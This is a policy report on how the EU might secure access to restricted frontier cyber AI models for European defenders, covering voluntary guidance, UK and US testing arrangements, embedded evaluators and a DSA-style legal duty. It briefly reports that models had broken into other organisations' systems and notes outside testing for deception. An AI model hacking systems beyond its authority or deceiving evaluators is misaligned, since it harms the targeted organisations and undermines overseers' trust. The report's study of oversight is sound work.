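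Finally, providers may cooperate to avoid a law. The EU has used this approach before, with phone chargers. In 2009 the Commission persuaded the leading phone makers to sign a voluntary agreement on a common charger. The agreement led most of the industry to settle on a few connectors, but Apple, the main holdout, kept its own. In 2022 the EU passed a law that made USB-C compulsory, which forced Apple to switch.

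That threat is weaker for AI models. Henna Virkkunen has ruled out legislation to accompany the action plan, though the Commission could later cite an ignored Blueprint as evidence that a law is needed. A provider might reasonably expect to release dozens of models before such a law took effect. The threat could still influence its long-term policy on access, but would be unlikely to speed up a decision about any one model.

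ENISA's wait for Anthropic's models gives a rough idea of how much time guidance could save. The 156 days from the announcement of Mythos Preview to ENISA's confirmed use break down as follows:

| Stage | Days | What the Blueprint might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Before reports of an offer | 55 | Early notice and clear criteria might have brought an offer sooner |
| Talks before the US directive | 11 | Standard security terms might have shortened the talks |
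| US directive in force | 18 | Nothing, though contingency measures might have softened the effect |
| From the end of the directive to confirmed use | 72 | Standard terms might have helped, but US limits on Mythos 5 explain an unknown part of the delay |

Guidance could in principle have addressed much of the delay, because for most of those months no known order blocked access. This assumes that Anthropic would have accepted Europe's standard terms. If it had insisted on its own, the two sides would have had to negotiate over the Blueprint as well.

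### The complaint that Europe has no leverage

Critics saw the action plan as a typical EU response, in which officials produce paperwork instead of solving a difficult problem. Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* that the Commission had little to offer beyond recommendations and an attempt to negotiate with American companies. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, thought the dependence extended beyond the models. She told the Parliament that Europe has strong researchers but relies on others' infrastructure and has too few companies at the frontier.

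The Commission says both providers and users need clarity. In her *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen presented the Blueprint as help for both, because it would set out how to identify who gets access and on which terms. It would also give the EU something to align with its international partners. She added that organisations must learn to use the models as well as get access to them. To help them do so, the Commission plans a secure testing platform, which its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as a service for sectors such as energy, transport, health and finance.

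The Commission largely agrees with its critics about leverage. In its action plan, it warns that Europe will remain a "vulnerable user" of other countries' systems unless it builds its own computing capacity, models and data infrastructure. The Commission expects this to cost hundreds of billions of euros, only part of which can come from public money. Even on optimistic assumptions, that investment will not produce a European rival to Mythos in time for a bank that needs such a model now.

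As critics say, a recommendation cannot change a provider's mind when the provider has nothing to lose by ignoring it, but unwillingness was only one of the obstacles in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both made offers by June, and the remaining work was largely to settle who would use the models, on which systems and under what safeguards. Guidance that improves the paperwork is a sensible way to reduce that kind of delay.

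Having no power over providers can even be an advantage. Bertuzzi reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had favoured evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute because the institute cannot regulate them. This can't be the whole explanation, since providers also let the US Department of Commerce's testing centre examine their models, and Commerce has considerable power over them. Still, whether the recipient can regulate providers matters for the Blueprint's request for early information. A company may hesitate to describe an unfinished access programme to the Commission, which can fine it, but might talk more freely to ENISA if the agency did not have to pass the details on to the AI Office. The plan does not address whether ENISA would have to do so, and the Commission could easily settle this in the final text.

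### What became of the White House commitments?

The best-known voluntary promises in AI date from July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year, Apple last. The commitments included testing models with outside experts, protecting model weights from theft and helping people recognise AI-generated content. None gave an outside organisation a right to use a model, so the companies' record on these commitments is evidence about how they treat voluntary promises in general.

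*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used a detailed rubric to score all 16 companies on what they had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple scored lowest at 13%, and the average was a little over 50%. The top six, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each scored at least 60% and were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

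These scores don't show how many promises the companies broke, because a company that guards its weights well may score badly if it publishes little about how it does so. The high scores are ambiguous too, because the leading developers might have tested their models and published safety reports without any promise to the White House. The researchers concluded only that, two years later, the public still couldn't tell what many companies had done. They blamed vague wording and the lack of any mechanism for monitoring the commitments or informing the public about them.

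The Blueprint could avoid the first fault, since the Commission intends to write clear criteria for each type of organisation. It may repeat the second, because the plan provides for sharing information among organisations that already have access, but not for a public account of which providers follow the guidance. The plan also includes no step at which providers would agree to follow the Blueprint, whereas the companies had at least promised to keep the White House commitments. Asking providers to sign the Blueprint, as they sign the Code of Practice, would not legally oblige them to give anyone access, but critics could hold those that signed to their promise.

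### The UK institute loses access, then regains it

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have since let it test their models before release without a law requiring them to. Unlike ENISA, the institute had money, experienced testers and several years of working with the companies, and it got the first Mythos model months before ENISA got any. Until September 2026, the arrangement looked like the best case for voluntary access.

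On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, and similar American organisations did receive the model. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American developers. OpenAI was still cooperating, and the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that week.

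A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The official reason was to secure American systems before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that a senior official had told Politico this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, either American officials had finished with Astra before the British testers started, or OpenAI had not followed the policy. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to three other models, Claude Opus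 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had released on 22 September.

The administration dropped the request within three weeks of Politico's report. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that developers could again give the institute early access without defying the White House. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change and confirmed it the same day. He said he was "very confident" the institute would be able to test the latest models, but *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) also quoted his warning that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The institute has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, as it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

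Britain lost its access through a request that had no known legal force, so in that sense guidance without obligations can change what providers do. Such a request works because of what the government might do if the provider refuses. Anthropic had seen in June what the Department of Commerce could do to a company's products, so it had good reason to take a request from Washington seriously.

The Commission has some power of this kind, since its investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic give both companies a reason to stay on good terms with it. But it cannot fine a provider for refusing access to European defenders. A provider that ignored the Blueprint might lose some goodwill in Brussels during the investigations, while one that ignored the White House might immediately lose its foreign customers. If the two governments made opposite requests, an American company would be unlikely to follow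 the European one.

In June, the think tank RUSI warned in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that decisions about who may use these models were quietly moving out of open politics. The British case supports this. The public learned of the restriction from leaks, and Britain reversed it through private lobbying that few smaller countries could match.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

Providers' arrangements with private evaluators have been more stable and have gone deeper over time. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* dates the company's support for independent tests of early model versions to the launch of GPT-4. In reply to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI reported working with the British and American institutes and with three private evaluators. It gave outside assessors early versions of its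 o3 model and the candidates for final release. Outside tests of GPT-5 covered risks including deception, planning laboratory work and offensive hacking.

The American government also tests models under agreements that are formally voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government's AI institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to major models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews, according to Stan.

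In early 2026, several companies let METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examine their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company shared the models' unedited written reasoning and told METR how it used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. It plans to repeat the exercise periodically, whether or not a company is about to release a model. This matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside hears of it.

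Two companies went further in the autumn. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had received access much like its own employees', and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), published in mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR; Apollo Research, which tests models for deception; and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally.

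| Arrangement | What the evaluators get | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's exercise, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, and non-public information about their use | Companies approve which non-public information METR may disclose |
| Anthropic and METR, October 2026 | Employee-like access for six people | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
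| OpenAI and four assessors, November 2026 | Access within a scope agreed with each assessor | Assessors publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

The right to redact is less worrying than a veto, since METR can still publish a conclusion that Anthropic dislikes, even if it must omit some of the evidence. Delay could matter more, because if an assessor finds a danger shortly before a launch but publishes a month afterwards, the public learns too late to influence the release. OpenAI can only ask for a delay, but an assessor that wants the company to renew its access may find it hard to refuse. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish, so METR's terms are a poor guide to what a typical evaluator can expect.

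Regulation's contribution to these agreements is hard to judge. In August the Commission had formally asked some leading developers how much access they gave to external evaluators, and Anthropic and OpenAI both announced deeper access within three months. But over the summer both companies had also been explaining how their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which gave them a strong reason to invite outside scrutiny. METR's first exercise took place before either the Commission's questions or those incidents became public.

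### Would providers treat defenders as well as evaluators?

The British and American testing agreements and the work of METR and the other assessors all concern access for evaluation. They show that providers will open even their unreleased models to outsiders when they gain something from it. An evaluator gives a provider independent evidence about whether its model is safe, which the provider cannot produce itself. A defender mostly offers money, along with repairs to its own software. A large bank is therefore an attractive user, perhaps more so than a critical evaluator, while a small hospital can offer little money and few repairs.

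Access for use also involves far more people than access for evaluation. Anthropic could choose each of six METR staff and negotiate their terms individually, but it could not do this for the hundreds of thousands of users it expects to need advanced cyber tools. Shared criteria and vetting would therefore save much more effort in access for use than in evaluation. This is a point in the Blueprint's favour that can't be seen in the evaluation record.

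Britain's experience with Washington is also relevant to European organisations. The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received new models, and that reason applies at least as much to a French grid operator as to a British testing institute. A European organisation that met every criterion in the Blueprint could still have to wait for an American review to finish.

Providers' own programmes offer more direct evidence about defenders' access. Anthropic and OpenAI had both opened theirs to applications from European companies by October, before the Commission had published any guidance. A large European firm with a capable security team can already apply, so the Blueprint would mainly give it a second set of criteria to meet. The Blueprint could do more for organisations that lack the staff to apply, or that a provider has no commercial reason to vet. A regional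 hospital would benefit most if a public body vouched for it and helped it fix the flaws the model found.

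## Could a law require providers to grant access?

The EU could pass a law that makes providers give vetted European organisations access to frontier models. The Digital Services Act (DSA), its 2022 law on online platforms, already has a similar rule that makes the largest platforms open internal data to approved researchers. That rule has worked slowly, and a rule for AI models would need much shorter deadlines. A binding duty could change the decision of a provider that finds granting access slightly unprofitable, but it would fail when the provider's home government forbids access and threatens a heavier punishment than the EU does.

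EU courts would probably accept compulsory access in principle. EU law protects companies' freedom to conduct a business, which includes choosing their customers, but legislators can limit it for a good enough reason. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), a broadcaster with exclusive rights to football matches objected to a law that let competitors show news extracts of up to 90 seconds and pay only the technical cost of access. The Court of Justice upheld the law because it served the public's interest in information. Giving access to a frontier model is a much heavier burden than sharing short extracts, so legislators would need strong evidence that defenders need the model and that milder measures would not work.

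### What the law would have to specify

A law that only told providers to "grant access" would be easy to evade. A provider could offer a heavily filtered version of the model, set a price that hospitals could not pay, or reply after the model was out of date. Researchers already have this problem with the DSA, which never defines the "data" that platforms must share. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms exploit this gap by interpreting "data" to mean only predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised figures.

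A workable law requiring access would have to specify which models it covers, who may use them, who vets applicants, what users pay and how users must protect their access. It would also need deadlines, a list of acceptable reasons for refusal, a way to appeal and a penalty.

Deciding which models a law should cover is difficult. A user threshold like the DSA's, whose strictest rules apply to services with more than 45 million users in the EU, would have missed Mythos Preview, which had only about 50 partner organisations while European authorities were asking for access. The AI Act's computing threshold would cover too many models, including some with no unusual skill at hacking. A test of cyber ability would suit the purpose better. On the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level cyber tasks, Mythos scored 68.6% and a second developer's model scored 71.4%, according to *Restricting the Model,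 Missing the System* (2026). A law could apply to models that score above a set threshold on tests like these, if officials could raise the threshold as ordinary models improved.

The law would also have to define how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues have tried to do this for evaluators. They treat their lowest level of access as adequate only for minor updates and low-risk models, and interpret the Code of Practice to mean that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A rule for defenders would specify other terms, such as how much code an organisation can scan each month and which safety filters the provider may leave on.

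Legislators could also choose a lighter duty of equal treatment. A provider that admitted American banks would have to consider European banks on the same terms, but it could still withhold the model from everyone. This would address much of the European complaint about Project Glasswing, but it would do little for a small water company if the provider had admitted no water companies anywhere.

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, step by step

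Researchers who study social media long relied on access that companies could withdraw. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its CrowdTangle tool the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers a legal route to data for studying "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content. They apply to the platform for public data, while a national regulator vets those who want internal data, such as records of what an algorithm recommended to users.

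The regulator's route is the better template for AI models, because it takes the choice of recipients away from the company. The details are in Article 40 and in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025):

1. The platform publishes a catalogue of its data and suggests how researchers could use it safely. Researchers can ask for data outside the catalogue, and the regulator can set different conditions.
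2. The researcher applies through the Commission's online portal. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure, show that they need it, study risks in the EU and promise to publish their results free of charge.
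3. The regulator in the platform's EU base, often Ireland, has 80 working days to decide. It can take longer if it explains why, and it must give reasons for a refusal.
4. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets the dates and conditions of access. It can make researchers work in a secure environment that logs what they do. It also publishes a summary.
5. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing it would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to decide. Commercial objections can justify stricter conditions but not an automatic refusal.
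6. A platform that still disagrees can ask for mediation at its own expense, though the regulator doesn't have to take part. If mediation fails, the regulator's decision stands. Either side can go to court at any point.
7. The platform gives researchers access and the documentation they need to understand the data. The regulator can end access later if they stop meeting the conditions, as a legal analysis on Mondaq points out.

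The Commission enforces the duty and can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). That is twice the AI Act's maximum for providers of general-purpose models.

Article 40 already applies to one frontier provider's service, ChatGPT, which the Commission placed under the DSA's strictest rules in August 2026. The Commission classified ChatGPT as a search engine because the law has no category for very large AI platforms, as Bruns (2026) noted in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Researchers can therefore ask for internal data about ChatGPT's effects on Europeans. A security firm could not use Article 40 to get OpenAI's restricted cyber models, because it has commercial interests and wants to use a product rather than study a risk.

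### What researchers have obtained so far

The portal opened in late October 2025. By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had yet obtained any data. Some may have done so since, but the legal right gave no researcher access to data in its first six months.

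One team applied for TikTok data on the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator refused 114 days later because the application did not meet five of the seven conditions. For example, the applicants had not proved their status as researchers or said enough about their independence from commercial interests. Yet two of them had taken part in a pilot whose participants discussed the procedure thoroughly, according to the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). A hospital's IT department would need a lot of help to apply successfully under a similar procedure.

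The regulator took about as long as the rules allow, but the rules allow too much time for AI models. Eighty working days is 16 weeks, or 112 calendar days, and Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 after 84. If a platform used every stage of the procedure and access had to wait for mediation, the maximum would be:

112 (regulator's decision) + 15 (request for changes) + 15 (reply) + 7 (request for mediation) + 28 (choice of mediator) + 56 (mediation) = 233 days

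That ignores public holidays and any extension. ENISA waited 156 days for Mythos Preview with no legal right at all.

The route for public data has been quicker for some researchers, but the platforms themselves vet the applications. Bruns cites tracking figures showing that X rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. X may have received weaker applications, but such a large gap suggests that the result depends heavily on the company. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14* reports that researchers also faced inconsistent forms, stalling and poor data in the first year.

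Penalties have been slow too. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers, and gave it 90 working days to fix the problem, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission had opened its investigation two years earlier. A fine after two years may still improve a company's general policy, but it would come too late for a defender who needed access to a particular model.

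### Adapting the rule to AI models

| Term | Article 40 | What a duty to open models would need |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Data held by services with over 45 million EU users | Each provider's current models above a set level of cyber ability, so that a new version doesn't require a new application |
| Recipients | Researchers without commercial interests | Infrastructure operators, public agencies and security firms, many of them commercial |
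| Vetting | Regulator in the platform's EU base | Probably one EU body, since most frontier providers are based outside the EU |
| Price | None set for the data | The provider's usual price or a cap, since every query uses computing power |
| Security | Regulator sets conditions | Minimum standards for staff, passwords and logging |
| Time limit | 80 working days, then any disputes | Days or a few weeks, with limited access during disputes |
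| Grounds for refusal | No such data; danger to security or confidential information | Evidence that the applicant is unsafe, a real shortage of computing capacity or a foreign legal ban |
| Appeal | Mediation and the courts | A fast technical panel, then the courts |
| Penalty | Up to 6% of turnover | A similar fine, plus daily payments for delay |

Mistakes with a model can hurt more people than mistakes with data. A researcher who leaks platform data exposes the people it describes and the company's secrets, while an intruder who gets into a hospital's account on a Mythos-class model could attack organisations that never dealt with the hospital. The law should therefore specify who is liable for misuse. If a public body approves an applicant and the provider follows all the conditions, it would be unfair to hold the provider liable for misuse by a customer it did not choose.

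Models are in one respect easier to protect than sensitive data, because structured access already provides a secure environment, whereas regulators have to build or approve one for data.

Price may be less of an obstacle than it appears. Anthropic's testers spent just under $20,000 on a thousand runs over OpenBSD, so similar exercises for 1,000 European operators would cost about $20 million in total. The same number of tokens would cost about $6.4 million at the starting prices of Mythos 5.2. Public funds could cover that for hospitals. Expertise would be harder to supply. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* attributes its bug-finding results to months of design work and specialist knowledge as well as to the model.

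### Who has proposed compulsory access?

Nobody appears to have published a detailed legal proposal for making providers give defenders access to frontier models. European politicians have demanded access without explaining how a law would secure it. In May, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quoted a member of the European Parliament as saying that the EU "must have access to Mythos on equal terms". Her French colleague Sandro Gozi said that Europe must not be excluded from technologies essential to cybersecurity, but concluded that it should depend less on private companies.

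The scheme from Toh and Jain would give a public body the most control over access. They compare three ways to decide which tier a model belongs to. Developers could decide themselves, which is fast but leaves them unchecked. Regulators could set legal thresholds, which carry authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer the third option, in which independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would certify each model's tier and govern who can use it. Their scheme requires structured access for auditors and for testers who attack the model to find its weaknesses. Legislators could turn eligibility into a right by requiring providers to serve every organisation the public body approves.

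*Sovereign by necessity?* has a similar goal but relies on persuasion. It proposes that governments encourage providers to build schemes that preserve access for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders, even when a provider or government cuts off everyone else.

Most of the stronger proposals that followed Mythos would restrict release. Just Security called for regulators to have the power to test dangerous models and pause their release. *After Mythos*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes independent checks before release and a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a model is acceptably safe. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* points out that EU law doesn't usually leave critical decisions about medicines, planes or chemicals to companies. None of these powers would have given a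 European bank access to Mythos any sooner. But the comparison with medicines also supports a duty to supply, since EU law requires a company that sells an authorised medicine to ensure continued supplies to pharmacies, within the limits of its responsibilities.

CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, doubts that a new law is needed because, in its view, the AI Act already covers most of what is required. That is reasonable if the aim is to make providers assess risks, but not if it is to get defenders access. CEPS also asks who counts as a defender, since Glasswing began with very large companies. A law requiring access would have to specify who must receive it.

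### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows when guidance is enough, when a legal duty helps and when neither does. The numbers are invented and in arbitrary units. Suppose a provider gains 5 from admitting a European operator, loses 4 to vetting it and expects to lose 2 from possible misuse. Admitting the operator would leave the provider 1 worse off, so it refuses.

Guidance with shared vetting and standard security terms might cut the costs to 2.5 and 1.5. The provider would then gain 1 by granting access, so it would do so without the threat of a penalty. A legal duty without guidance leaves the original costs in place but adds an expected penalty of 5 for refusing, for example a 50% chance that the Commission imposes a fine of 10. The provider then loses 1 by granting access and 5 by refusing, so it grants access unless it can leave the EU market for less than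 1.

| Situation | Grant access | Refuse | Leave the EU | Provider's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance or duty | 5 − 4 − 2 = −1 | 0 | −3 | Refuse |
| Guidance | 5 − 2.5 − 1.5 = +1 | 0 | −3 | Grant |
| Duty, leaving costs 3 | −1 | −5 | −3 | Grant |
| Duty, leaving costs 0.5 | −1 | −5 | −0.5 | Leave |
| Guidance and a home-government ban | 1 − 50 = −49 | 0 | −3 | Refuse |
| Duty and a home-government ban | −1 − 50 = −51 | −5 | −3 | Leave |

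If the provider's home government bans access with a penalty of 50, neither guidance nor the duty secures it. The last row also shows that a badly written duty can drive the provider out of Europe. Under the duty alone, the provider stays and grants access, but once its own government forbids that, leaving costs less than paying the European fine. If the law suspended the fine during a foreign ban, the provider could refuse access without being fined and stay in Europe.

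Guidance and a duty work better together than they appear to in the table. If guidance cuts the provider's costs, granting access earns it 1 even under the duty, so it has no reason to leave, however little it would lose by leaving. The duty would then matter mainly for providers whose costs stayed high. The chance of enforcement matters as much as the size of the fine. If the Commission were only 5% likely to impose the fine of 10, the expected penalty would be 0.5 and the provider would rather refuse access.

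The example assumes the provider knows all these numbers, deals with one applicant once and cares only about its own gains and losses. Real providers also think about their reputation and the precedent for later applicants. The example leaves out the benefit to the operator and the harm that misuse could do to others, so it predicts what the provider will do but doesn't show whether access is a good idea. It also treats access as all or nothing. If the provider could satisfy the letter of the law by offering a slow, heavily filtered model and lose only 0.5, it would choose that over granting real access and losing 1.

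### Would a duty do more harm than good?

The most serious objection is that forced access would spread dangerous abilities. Unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement, when few organisations had it, and a legal duty to grant access would create many more accounts that intruders could steal. Providers could reduce this risk by setting strict security conditions, or, if the law allowed it, by giving weaker organisations a product that returns only patches and alerts. The risk also falls as competitors catch up. By 30 April, just over three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK institute had published its results for the second developer's model, which completed the same 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts.

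That evidence also weakens the case for a legal duty to grant access. If a second provider offers a similar model and accepts European applicants, those refused by the first can go there. A duty is most useful in the first weeks after a breakthrough, when no substitute exists, but granting access is also most dangerous then. Legislators could first require access for national cyber agencies and the largest infrastructure operators, then extend the duty to other applicants as the model's abilities become common.

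Providers might also respond by delaying European releases or skipping Europe entirely. Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months after its American launch in 2023, and in 2024 Apple held back new AI features there, blaming EU competition rules. The AI Act's duties begin only when a model reaches the EU market, and an access duty that worked the same way would reward providers for leaving Europeans out. The law could instead cover any provider that sells models in the EU and has shared a new one with outside organisations anywhere. A provider that had shared a new model could then avoid the duty only by giving up its whole European business, which raises the cost of leaving in the example above. The duty would still not apply to a model that a provider kept entirely to itself.

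Officials may be better placed than providers to choose who gets access, though critics of regulation may doubt it. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, accepts that providers often see a model's dangers first, but argues that they lack the full context in which each customer acts. A national regulator, for example, is likely to know better than Anthropic which Slovak water company supplies a large hospital, but less likely to know whether a new model could defeat that company's security. The DSA divides the work sensibly by letting the regulator choose recipients and the provider object on security grounds with evidence. But the DSA's slow start suggests that a public body would need far more technical staff, and might have to automatically approve organisations already on official infrastructure lists.

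Trade retaliation is a more immediate problem. When the Commission fined X, PBS's *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros* (2025) reported that the fine risked renewed tension with Washington. Later that month, the US trade representative threatened European companies with fees and restrictions over EU digital rules, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who championed the DSA, from entering the United States.

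The Commission can reply that the DSA treats all companies alike. *EU's Six-Week DSA Review Risks Becoming a Box-Ticking Exercise* (Scott, 2026) reports that 86% of the €870 million in DSA fines fell on the Chinese companies AliExpress and Temu. A duty to open restricted frontier models would be harder to defend as neutral, because nearly all the models Europeans were asking for in 2026 came from American companies. Washington could also retaliate by restricting the models. The EU would therefore be wise to keep the duty narrow and negotiate over it before passing it, even though negotiation might weaken it.

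### When two governments give contrary orders

If an EU law required Anthropic to give a French grid operator access to its models and an American order like the one in June forbade it, the company would have to break one or the other. Courts generally don't excuse a company from their own law because a foreign law forbids compliance, but they may reduce the penalty if the company tried in good faith to comply.

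American courts have dealt with this problem mainly in disputes over evidence held abroad. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company sued to recover assets that the United States had seized during the Second World War. An American court ordered it to produce a Swiss bank's records, but the Swiss authorities forbade this. The company produced what it could and sought permission to release more. The Supreme Court held that the order was valid but that the lower court should not have dismissed the case, because the company had been unable to comply and had not acted in bad faith.

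A court is likely to be less sympathetic to a company that makes less effort to comply. In 1984 an American appeals court upheld fines totalling $1.825 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank that had been slow to hand over records from its Caribbean branches. The bank cited local secrecy laws, but the courts found that it had not made a good-faith effort to comply.

The closest European case is *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland* (2021). The EU's blocking statute forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. Telekom Deutschland ended an Iranian state bank's telephone and internet contracts after the United States restored sanctions on Iran. Its parent company earned about half its revenue in the United States, so it risked large losses by defying the sanctions. The Court of Justice held that ending the contracts to obey the sanctions would breach the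 statute and could be void. But it told the German court to weigh voiding the termination against the losses Telekom might suffer, and to consider that the company had apparently not asked the European Commission for an exemption.

An American AI provider would have a stronger excuse than Telekom. Its engineers and many of its servers are in the United States, where deliberately breaching export controls can lead to up to 20 years in prison. A European court might still find that the provider had broken EU law, but it would probably impose a small fine or none if the provider had applied for an American licence and kept supplying whatever the order allowed. The EU could add American AI controls to the blocking statute, which would put pressure on the providers' European subsidiaries but would not protect their American staff from prosecution.

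It would be better to settle the conflict in the law itself. The law could suspend the duty while a written foreign order was in force, if the company showed the order to the Commission and applied for a licence. It could also require access to resume within a few days of the order ending. That deadline might have shortened ENISA's 72-day wait after the American order ended. A European law could not have overridden any remaining American limits, but it could have required Anthropic to identify them.

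An informal request from the US government would not normally excuse a provider's breach of a European duty, because such a request need not have legal force. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, no known law forbade it to serve Europeans. A provider facing a similar request could tell Washington that it needs a formal order to avoid a European fine. The US government might then issue one, and European applicants would still have to wait. But the provider could challenge a formal order in court, which it could not easily do with an informal request.

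## What can transparency and verification achieve without a right of access?

If providers published their access decisions, applicants could prepare better and outsiders could see whether similar organisations got similar treatment, but a provider could still turn anyone away. No law in California, New York or the EU currently requires providers to publish whom they admitted to a restricted model or refused. Providers and recipients can also check on each other, and an auditor can check the provider's decisions, but these checks depend on records that one side often wants to keep private.

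### What a provider could publish

A provider that plans a staged release could publish:

- the date on which it expects to open the model to each group;
- the criteria for belonging to a group;
- how many organisations applied and how many it admitted, by type and country;
- how many it refused, and why;
- what has to happen before it admits the next group.

Expected access dates would mainly help organisations prepare. A hospital that expects access in October can budget for it and find someone to repair the flaws the model will uncover. The date may slip, but a revised date with an explanation is still useful.

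Criteria help only if an applicant can check whether it meets them. It can check for "two-factor login on every account and a named person on call", but not for "adequate security". The number of applications matters as well as the number of admissions. If a provider has admitted no Portuguese banks, either it refused them or none applied, and Portugal's government would respond differently in each case.

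A provider would find the conditions for the next stage the hardest to write. If Anthropic had published a threshold, such as the share of attack attempts a filter must block in an outside test, outsiders could have judged what changed in the week between its warning about weak safeguards and its release of Fable 5.

Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get new models first and that safety evaluations be as transparent as practicable. Readers of a published evaluation can learn why a provider held a model back, but not why it gave one bank access and refused another.

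Secrecy also favours organisations with good contacts. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out when the White House previewed its unpublished review framework. Unpublished access criteria have a similar effect on applicants, because a large bank can ask the provider informally about its criteria, while a town's water company probably can't.

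### What the law requires now

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include, among other things, the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer (DLA Piper, 2025). Under the law, a model is deployed once a third party can use it, unless the main purpose of that access is to develop or evaluate the model. A restricted release like Project Glasswing should therefore require a report, as a public launch does.

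The report must also cover restrictions on use, but only "generally applicable" ones, so it doesn't have to include a decision about one applicant. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* adds that the reports summarise risk assessments and outside evaluations. These summaries could show that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, but they don't have to show who was given access.

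Another SB 53 rule would suit access decisions well. A developer that makes a "material modification" to its published safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If the same rule covered access criteria, a provider that raised its security requirements after the first group had joined would have to disclose and justify the change. DLA Piper points out that the law doesn't define "material modification", so a provider could decide that a change was too small to report.

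New York's RAISE Act does not apply until 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments align the Act with California's law and give the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules. The department might eventually ask for more detail about restricted releases. Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* describes duties to file disclosures, publish risk documents and report safety incidents, none of which would require a provider to explain to a New York bank why it was refused access.

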